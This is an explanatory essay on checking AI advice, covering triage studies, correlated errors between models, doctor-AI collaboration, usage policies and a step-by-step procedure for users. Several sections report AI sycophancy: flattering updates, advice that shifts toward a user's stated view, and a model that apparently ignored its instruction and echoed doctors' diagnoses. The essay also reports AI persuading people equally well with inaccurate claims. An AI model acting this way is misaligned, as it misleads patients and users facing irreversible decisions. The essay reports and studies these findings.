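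OpenAI replied in the KIOS report that the study didn't represent the way people actually use ChatGPT. The criticism has some merit, since the prompt forbade the chatbot to ask questions and made it answer with a single letter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though not on ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models rated 17% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. With the rewritten cases and a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

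In every answer counted in the 50%, the model still told the patient to see a doctor soon, often the same day. Typical advice for the diabetic patient was to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or she couldn't check them. The scoring recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who read a sample of the answers considered most of them safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn that the models may also have given different advice in different formats, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

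Two other tests used different illnesses. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots rated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies too mild, but 763 of their 786 wrong answers were too urgent. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covered breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of high-risk cases too mild, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, based on only 50 answers each. A typical message in the psychiatric test was 564 words long and contained every fact the chatbot needed. Few frightened people write like that, so the error rate in ordinary use may be higher.

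A person at home who follows a chatbot's mistaken advice to go to the emergency department loses an evening and perhaps some money, but one who follows mistaken advice to wait may die. It makes sense to act on advice to go without confirming it, and to be much more careful about advice to wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise advise people with chest pain, shortness of breath or a changed mental state to seek care directly, though they don't tell people to give up AI tools.

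### How a chatbot's advice differs from a doctor's

A doctor can take a patient's pulse, press on her abdomen and notice that she is breathing fast, while a chatbot depends on what she types or uploads. ChatGPT Health narrows this gap by letting users add medical records and data from fitness apps. When Ramaswamy and colleagues included laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings, the overall accuracy of its advice rose from 55% to 78%. Most of the improvement was in cases where the patient could safely stay at home, and the extra data made no clear difference in emergencies.

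Additional information can also make a model's answers worse. One of their cases was a man with suicidal thoughts. All 16 answers displayed a crisis line banner when the case included no laboratory results, but none of the 16 did when it included normal results, even though blood tests don't measure suicide risk.

Doctors also follow up. A surgeon who decides to leave a foot ulcer alone for a week books an appointment to look at it again. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free answers made the urgency depend on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading or whether a symptom came back. That is often good advice, but the patient has to take the reading, remember the instruction and return to the conversation, because the chatbot won't check on her.

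Another difference is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter their views even when this makes its answers less accurate. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Human advisers flatter people too, but a surgeon who tells all his patients what they want to hear will see how they fare when they return to his clinic.

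Sycophancy makes a model's agreement less informative. Suppose a person is right about yes-or-no questions 60% of the time, and a model that hasn't been told his view is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time. Now suppose he reveals his view first, and the model's accuracy rises to 97% when he is right but falls to 70% when he is wrong. When they agree, they are now right only 83% of the time.

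Some participants in the Oxford trial asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which make it easy for a model to answer yes. A related weakness appeared in Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases. When a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, the chatbot's recommendation shifted in 13% of answers, compared with 3% otherwise. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, but nearly all the recommendations remained acceptable. A person can reduce the problem by asking for the case against what he plans to do, or by describing the facts without his own theory, much as the first doctor's conclusion can be withheld from the second.

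A doctor who gives careless advice can lose his licence or face a claim for negligence. A chatbot has no licence, and although its developer might have to pay damages, courts have barely begun to settle when. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Liability gives a doctor a reason to find out what he doesn't know before he recommends something drastic, and it gives an injured patient some hope of compensation. It doesn't guarantee that the doctor is right, and fear of it can make him order needless tests.

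Because of these differences, applying equal standards to AI systems and human experts currently leads to nearly the same advice as a rule of always confirming what an AI system says. The conversation is often the weak point, and a patient can't tell what she has failed to mention. Before an irreversible step, she should therefore have someone qualified take her history again, unless the delay would be more dangerous than a mistake or nobody suitable is available.

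### Why feeling convinced is weaker evidence

People often stop checking once an explanation convinces them. This is reasonable only if correct explanations convince them more often than incorrect ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had chosen the topics themselves and had prepared for about eight hours. In a separate experiment, an AI system persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers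 did.

The AI systems' persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from the number of claims they make. In a typical conversation they made about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers forced them to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

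In these conversations, which were about politics and charity, the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. A chatbot that a patient asks about her knee usually has no such instruction, but it will often give her a long answer full of medical claims she can't check. The experiments suggest that such an answer can convince her whether or not it is right. The effect on political opinions also faded from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points about five to ten months later. But a person can make an irreversible decision before the effect fades, for example by resigning or stopping a medicine the same afternoon.

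People can tell accurate chatbot answers from inaccurate ones to some extent, at least when the answers are short. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports an August 2025 study in which 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 brief chatbot answers about problems such as heartburn and chest pain. On average, 75% of participants thought an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% thought an inaccurate answer was accurate. If 80% of a chatbot's answers were accurate, a person who could tell them apart this well and thought an answer was accurate could raise her confidence in it from 80% to about 93%. If a large number of claims made accurate and inaccurate answers equally convincing, her confidence would stay at 80% even when she found an answer convincing.

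The average also hides how much worse participants were at spotting a bad answer about a headache with disturbed vision than one about heartburn, the less alarming case. For the headache, 36% thought the bad answer was accurate and only 42% thought it wasn't. For heartburn, 11% thought it was accurate. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician, so these figures are rough.

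A chatbot's confidence is no better as a guide. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate how sure they were, and 96% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots had underestimated. One participant in the Oxford trial explained his decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Whether disclaimers make people check

Many chatbots add a sentence advising the user to consult a professional. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, seven of the 15 answers carried a disclaimer, and its effect on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario. Whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference.

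The survey can't show whether disclaimers work. The wording changed from answer to answer, disclaimers didn't appear equally often on accurate and inaccurate advice, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. Participants reported what they would do about an imaginary rash, but people often intend to see a doctor and don't. More than half of the participants had never used a chatbot for medical advice.

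A standard disclaimer is still likely to do little. If it appears under every answer, users can't use it to tell which answers need checking, and they learn to skip it. A useful warning would depend on the case. For example, the AI system might explain that its advice to wait assumes the headache came on gradually, and that the user should call an ambulance if it began within seconds. The conditional answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test did something like this, although the benchmark accepted only a single letter and counted many of them as mistakes.

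### Company policies and the law

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without suitable involvement of a licensed professional. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including medicine, employment and credit, without human review. Ten weeks later the company launched ChatGPT Health and invited people to upload their medical records. OpenAI says the product supports medical care and does not replace it, but no doctor reads its answers before the user does. The policy makes whoever uses the service responsible, so a person asking about her own illness has to involve a professional herself.

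Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has stricter requirements for some uses. Under the usage policy that took effect in September 2025, organisations that use Claude to give consumers advice in high-risk fields such as health care, law and finance must have a qualified professional review the content before it is final. They must also disclose that they use AI. The review requirement is almost exactly the rule that a qualified human should confirm AI advice, but it is a contractual condition aimed at organisations advising others. It doesn't cover people who ask Claude a question directly.

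Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires checks by two people in one narrow area, high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face on a security camera against a database. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, although a false match could do the most damage in those fields. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027.

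The word "separately" matters because two officers who look at a screen together could repeat the mistake of the examiners in the Mayfield fingerprint case. Even separate checks may fail when a computer search has picked out a stranger with a very similar face.

AI systems increasingly act as well as advise, for instance by editing files or sending messages, and developers publish guidelines on when a system should stop and ask. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions and says that waiting for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. It also recommends making choices reversible where possible, so that work can continue in the meantime. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, similarly favours methods that are easy to undo and checking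 with the user about harmful side effects. These guidelines describe intended behaviour, and a system may not always follow them. Confirmation also gives little protection if the person approves without looking, as may well happen after dozens of routine requests, even when the next one is to delete the only copy of a database.

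## Who or what can check an AI system's advice

Someone who wants to check advice from an AI system can ask the same model again, ask a different model or ask a person. The first two take seconds and are often free, so most people will try them first. As with a second surgeon's opinion, the second answer is useful only if it would probably differ when the first one is wrong.

### Asking the same model again

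A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answer to a question can change from one conversation to the next. People may be reassured when the answer stays the same. Some developers apply the same idea by having a model answer a question many times, keeping the most common answer and treating the level of agreement as a measure of confidence.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this idea with data from a graduate computer science course. The 53 participants put hard questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, 50 times each. One set, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. On 77% of these, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

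Across all the science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time, rising only to 52% when the model was consistent, so consistency was almost no evidence of accuracy. Consistency meant more for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when asked to reason step by step, which was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it was consistent. For GPT-4.1, inconsistency was a more useful sign. Ding's figures imply that when fewer than 80% of its attempts agreed, its most common answer was right only about 35% of the time.

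The questions were chosen for their difficulty and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the result doesn't mean that half of a current chatbot's consistent answers are wrong. But Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on three newer Claude models, the latest being Opus 4.7.

Asking the same model again can reveal a random slip, but a model that learned something false in training will probably repeat it every time. Ding also traced part of the consistency to a tendency to choose answers in a particular position on the list. It therefore helps to put the options in a different order and start a new conversation. The old conversation still contains the first answer, and asking "Are you sure?" may only lead the model to defend that answer, or to drop a correct one because the user seems doubtful.

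The same model can also take on different roles. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had eight models write second opinions on published hospital cases. Each model first answered separately as several specialists, then combined and revised the opinions as a panel. Another language model, calibrated against doctors' ratings, scored the panel's reports higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The panel also used far more computation, so part of the improvement may have come from more attempts. Bokov and colleagues warn that agreement within such a panel doesn't show that it is right, since pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

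### Asking a different model

A model from a second company may make the same mistakes as the first, which would make it a less independent check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced matches about 13% and 33% of the time.

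Suppose two models both get the same 40 of 1,000 questions wrong, and on 60% of those 40 they give the same wrong answer. A user who asks both will see them agree on 24 of the 40 and get no warning. On the other 16 the answers differ, so the user learns that at least one is wrong.

Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who moves from one leading chatbot to another may therefore get a less independent second opinion than they would expect from the different brand names, although two accurate models also make fewer errors to share. Many of the models in this study are now old; Llama 3.1, for example, came out in July 2024.

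The overlap also appears in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the earlier formula for correlated opinions, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but the correlation was almost the same when Spiro left out the questions where this seemed likely.

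The figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both are off by 40 points in the same direction, though neither has made a mistake. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024.

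Newer models still share errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. It adjusted for wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give. On its scale, 0 means that two models give the same wrong answer as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they do so as often as possible.

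Tieman and Markou compressed the models' writing, as a zip program does, to find out which pairs differ most. If two texts take up much less space together than separately, they have patterns in common. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. An ordinary user can't make this comparison and can only choose a model from a different company.

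It is also better to ask the second model the original question than to ask it to mark the first model's answer. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A model that sees the first answer may also be biased towards it, as a doctor giving a second opinion can be.

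Checking one AI model's advice with another still has some value, because it takes only a minute and a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement should raise a user's confidence only a little, and it can't correct facts that the user got wrong or left out when asking both.

### Asking a person as well

Doctors and language models tend to make different mistakes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40,000 answers from doctors with those of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Depending on the model, the model's five suggestions omitted the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual doctor still named it 30% to 38% of the time. When both were wrong, a doctor and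 a model were less likely to name the same wrong disease than two models were.

Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine the answers, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to more accurate sources. One doctor and one model together did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. The earlier arithmetic, in which a weaker adviser never changed the decision, doesn't apply here because it concerned yes-or-no questions, and a diagnosis has thousands of possible answers.

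Suppose a model ranks gallstones first and an ulcer second, while a doctor ranks the ulcer first and doesn't mention gallstones. If first place earns one point, second place earns half a point and the doctor's points count for 80% of the model's, gallstones score 1 and the ulcer scores 1.3, so the doctor changes the answer despite being less accurate. Such a change usually helps, because two advisers who err for different reasons seldom name the same wrong disease.

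The doctors in this study never saw the models' suggestions, because a computer combined the answers afterwards. The models are old, and the platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to ordinary ones, so Zöller and colleagues expect the benefit in practice to be smaller.

A doctor usually reads the AI system's answer and then decides. Bokov and colleagues report that in two meta-analyses from 2026, one by Wang and colleagues, doctors who used a language model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis than doctors who didn't. The results varied widely, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. According to Amoei and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also found that a doctor and a model together did not reliably beat whichever of the two was better alone.

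### How wrong advice misleads doctors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

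The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. The second opinion looks beneficial for the average patient with a skin disease, though it could only harm patients whose doctor had been right the first time.

The citations partly explain who changed their minds. In 48 answers, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The difference is very large, though the numbers are small.

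The physicians were sensible to take the sources seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Supporting sources also raised physicians' acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 76.9%. But a real article can seem to support a wrong answer, for instance because it describes a similar disease, and a reader who checks only that the article exists won't notice.

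Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for following wrong advice when one could have known better. Training may not prevent it. Amoei and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received wrong recommendations from a language model were still 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate. Explanations don't reliably help either. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with a visual explanation.

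### Who should answer first?

Doctors can also influence the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a version of GPT-4 in one of two ways. One group entered a case and saw the model's analysis from the start. The other group worked out their own answers first, then entered them along with the case. The developers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers.

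The model seems to have ignored this instruction. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Everett and colleagues compared 58 of the model's answers with the first three diagnoses of doctors who had worked alone on the same cases. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. Each group had only 29 cases, so the 3% is a single case. But the cases were the same in both groups, so the difference suggests that the model was repeating the doctors' ideas. A doctor who sees all three diagnoses repeated may take this as confirmation.

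Asking the model first keeps the doctor from influencing its answer, but the model may then sway the doctor. In this trial, doctors who saw the model's analysis first still averaged 85% overall, compared with 82% for those who saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The model alone scored 87%, so following its advice was mostly a good idea.

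When the doctor should see the model's answer therefore depends on her role. If the aim is a high average score and the model is very good, she may as well see it early. If she is meant to catch the model's rare mistakes before an operation, she and the model should each answer before seeing the other's answer, like the second doctor who commits to a recommendation before reading the first report.

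### Adding another opinion to an AI system's advice

People with advice from an AI system could get someone else's opinion too, to avoid relying on the system too much. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, in three experiments with online workers. Participants decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that classified 15 of them correctly.

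The first experiment had 428 participants. Those who always saw another worker's judgement beside the AI model's followed the model less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer, and they felt more confident when they were right. In the second experiment, it made little difference whether the researchers said the extra opinion came from a person or from another AI model.

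Some of the extra opinions were poor. One group of workers agreed with the model on only 30% of the reviews, or six out of 20. Since the model was right about 15, anyone who agreed with it on only six could have been right about at most 11. Adding an adviser little better than a coin toss to one who is right 75% of the time is unlikely to help, so the result provides little evidence about what a good second adviser would do.

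The third experiment had 336 participants. A control group saw only the model's advice, and the rest could request a second opinion on any review, though most never did. Lu and colleagues compared those who asked at least once with similar people in the control group. When the second opinions usually agreed with the model, those who asked accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for the similar people in the control group, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. Their accuracy was also higher, at 73% compared with 69%, but this difference could be due to chance. When the second opinions usually disagreed with the model, they again rejected more of its right answers.

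This partly supports the view that people should ask only when the answer could change the decision. Participants asked slightly more often when the model was wrong, so their doubts may have been somewhat informative. But the comparison covers only 31 people with the better advisers, and those who ask for help may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Judging a film review is also very different from deciding about surgery. Doubt is a good reason to check an answer, but the doctors who trusted CORA's misleading citations probably felt little doubt.

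### When the human checker is weaker than the AI system

A human checker can make the result worse than the AI's alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In Everett and colleagues' later trial, doctors gained more from a system designed for collaboration, but they did no better than the model alone.

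The same pattern appears in Chanda and colleagues' figures. Their counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. The physicians would have done better by always following it than they did by judging its advice case by case. That doesn't show that they should stop judging its advice in the clinic, because the study used multiple-choice questions with all the facts written out. Real patients leave things out, and someone has to examine their skin.

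The earlier example of the surgeon who had to confirm every operation showed the harm in giving a less accurate person a veto. With the same figures, an AI system is right 95% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 230 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

The person's objections can still be a useful warning. She objects to 40 of the system's 50 mistakes, so only ten of the 770 cases on which they agree are errors. If a third independent adviser who is right 95% of the time settles the 230 disagreements, about 979 of the 1,000 decisions are right. If the third adviser is right only 80% of the time, the total is 944, slightly worse than following the system alone. So a weaker checker should be able to pause an irreversible step for long enough to get better evidence, but shouldn't decide the matter alone. Where delay is dangerous, the pause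 needs a time limit.

A person with weaker judgment than the AI system may also have better facts. A nurse who knows less medicine than the system may notice that a patient's recorded weight is wrong, and a daughter may know that her father stopped taking his tablets in March. It makes sense to ask such people about what they know and to take their objections on those points seriously, even when the system is better at drawing conclusions.

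### Mammograms and the second reader

Breast screening has provided a real-world test of how to divide work between radiologists and software. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores and one read the rest, all with access to the software's assessment.

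The new procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, with about the same rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused trouble. The trial therefore also counted the cancers found between screening rounds, many of which an earlier reading could have missed. There were about 1.6 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.8 without it, so replacing most of the second readings does not seem to have caused more cancers to be missed.

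A radiologist still read every mammogram in this trial. The software was mainly used to select the cases where a second radiologist's opinion was most likely to matter. If the software and the first radiologist both overlook a cancer, no second radiologist will see it. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that tumours that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. The trial's results suggest that this was not a serious problem overall, but they apply to one type of software in one country's screening programme. They don't show that a chatbot could do the same for other decisions.

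### Testing whether two checkers make the same mistakes

Before a hospital starts using an AI system, it can measure whether the system would catch its doctors' errors. Amoei and colleagues propose doing this with a paired-error audit. Doctors record their diagnosis and plan for each case without help. The hospital then gives a fixed version of the model the same information and compares both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the doctor is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong.

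Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how many of a doctor's mistakes they catch. Each may be right 90% of the time, while one fails on the cases that doctors also get wrong and the other catches most of the doctors' mistakes.

In Amoei and colleagues' invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the doctor is wrong in 8% of them, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so the doctor's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The actual rate is about twice that. Chanda and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation for real doctors, though with exam-style questions instead of a hospital's own patients.

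| | Audit example | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 cases | 736 answers |
| Both right | 845 | 473 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 80 | 171 |
| Only the AI system wrong | 60 | 48 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 44 |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 7 | 27 |

Both columns show more shared errors than we would expect if the errors were independent. By the earlier measure, the error correlation is about 0.10 in the audit example and 0.15 in Chanda and colleagues' study, far below the 0.77 Spiro reported for pairs of models. The first two figures aren't strictly comparable with Spiro's, but the difference fits Zöller and colleagues' finding that a doctor and a model differ more in their mistakes than two models do.

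Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate. That limit seems too strict as a general rule. In their example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the doctor gets wrong. If its errors were independent of the doctor's, it would be right in about 88 of them, so the model catches about eight fewer errors because of the overlap but is still a useful check. A hospital should also consider how serious the shared errors are, and they recommend a tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

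The test also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 cases, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of the time, because they would be expected to share only seven errors, too few to measure the rate precisely. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time. Few hospitals can have experts determine the right answer in that many cases.

A good audit result may not last. Doctors who learn to trust the model will start to repeat its mistakes, and a new version may be more accurate on average but fail more often on the cases that doctors get wrong. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with doctors who are using the model, and again after every major update. When the doctor and the model disagree, as they do in at least 140 of the 1,000 cases in the example, a second doctor who has not taken part should decide.

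### How patients see a doctor whom an AI system contradicts

Patients may think less of a doctor when an AI system disagrees with the doctor, whether or not the AI is right. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Dr. Alex also offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

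Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The increase in perceived uncertainty was especially strong among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The researchers had built the disagreement into the experiment, so it was not evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

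Dr. Alex was also a chatbot, playing a human doctor, and the effects appeared only among participants who found it human-like. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years might react differently. The stakes were low too, because nobody in the experiment faced an operation.

Cheng Chen, who led the study, suggests that doctors could mention the disagreement indirectly, for instance by saying that one of their tools has raised some points worth exploring. That may be enough for a minor question. But before an irreversible treatment, the patient should know about the disagreement, because it may be a reason to wait or ask someone else. S. Shyam Sundar, another of the researchers, recommends explaining why the AI system might have reached a different view, for example because its data come mostly from people unlike the patient. The patient can then judge that explanation, provided the doctor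 has a real reason to believe it.

### A procedure for ordinary users

An ordinary user can't run an audit, but can arrange the checks so that each has a fair chance of finding a mistake. Suppose an employee loses her job and a chatbot advises her to sign a severance agreement that would pay her three months' salary and end her right to sue. Once she signs, she probably can't undo the agreement. If somebody may be seriously ill, medical help should come before checks like these.

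1. She writes down the facts without her own theory or preference. She includes the whole agreement, her country, her length of service and what her manager told her, and asks the chatbot what else it would need to know. She answers those questions before she asks for advice.

2. She puts the same facts to the chatbot in a new conversation, in a different order. If the advice changes, she treats the question as open. If it stays the same, she is only slightly more confident than before.

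3. She asks a model from another company, without showing it the first answer. She looks for differences in the reasons as well as in the conclusion. If one model mentions a deadline for bringing a claim and the other doesn't, she has found something to look up.

4. She opens the sources. She checks that each one exists, that it supports the advice and that it applies to her. A real article about employment law is no help if it concerns another country or people on a different kind of contract.

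5. She takes the agreement and the list of facts to an employment lawyer, and asks for his view before she mentions the chatbot's. Then she shows him the chatbot's answer and asks whether it raises anything he hasn't considered. If she can't afford a lawyer, a union or a free legal advice service may be able to help.

6. If the lawyer and the chatbot disagree, she doesn't count votes. She asks the lawyer which fact or clause the disagreement depends on, and checks that. In the meantime she can ask her employer for another week, as long as the offer won't lapse and no legal deadline will pass while she waits.
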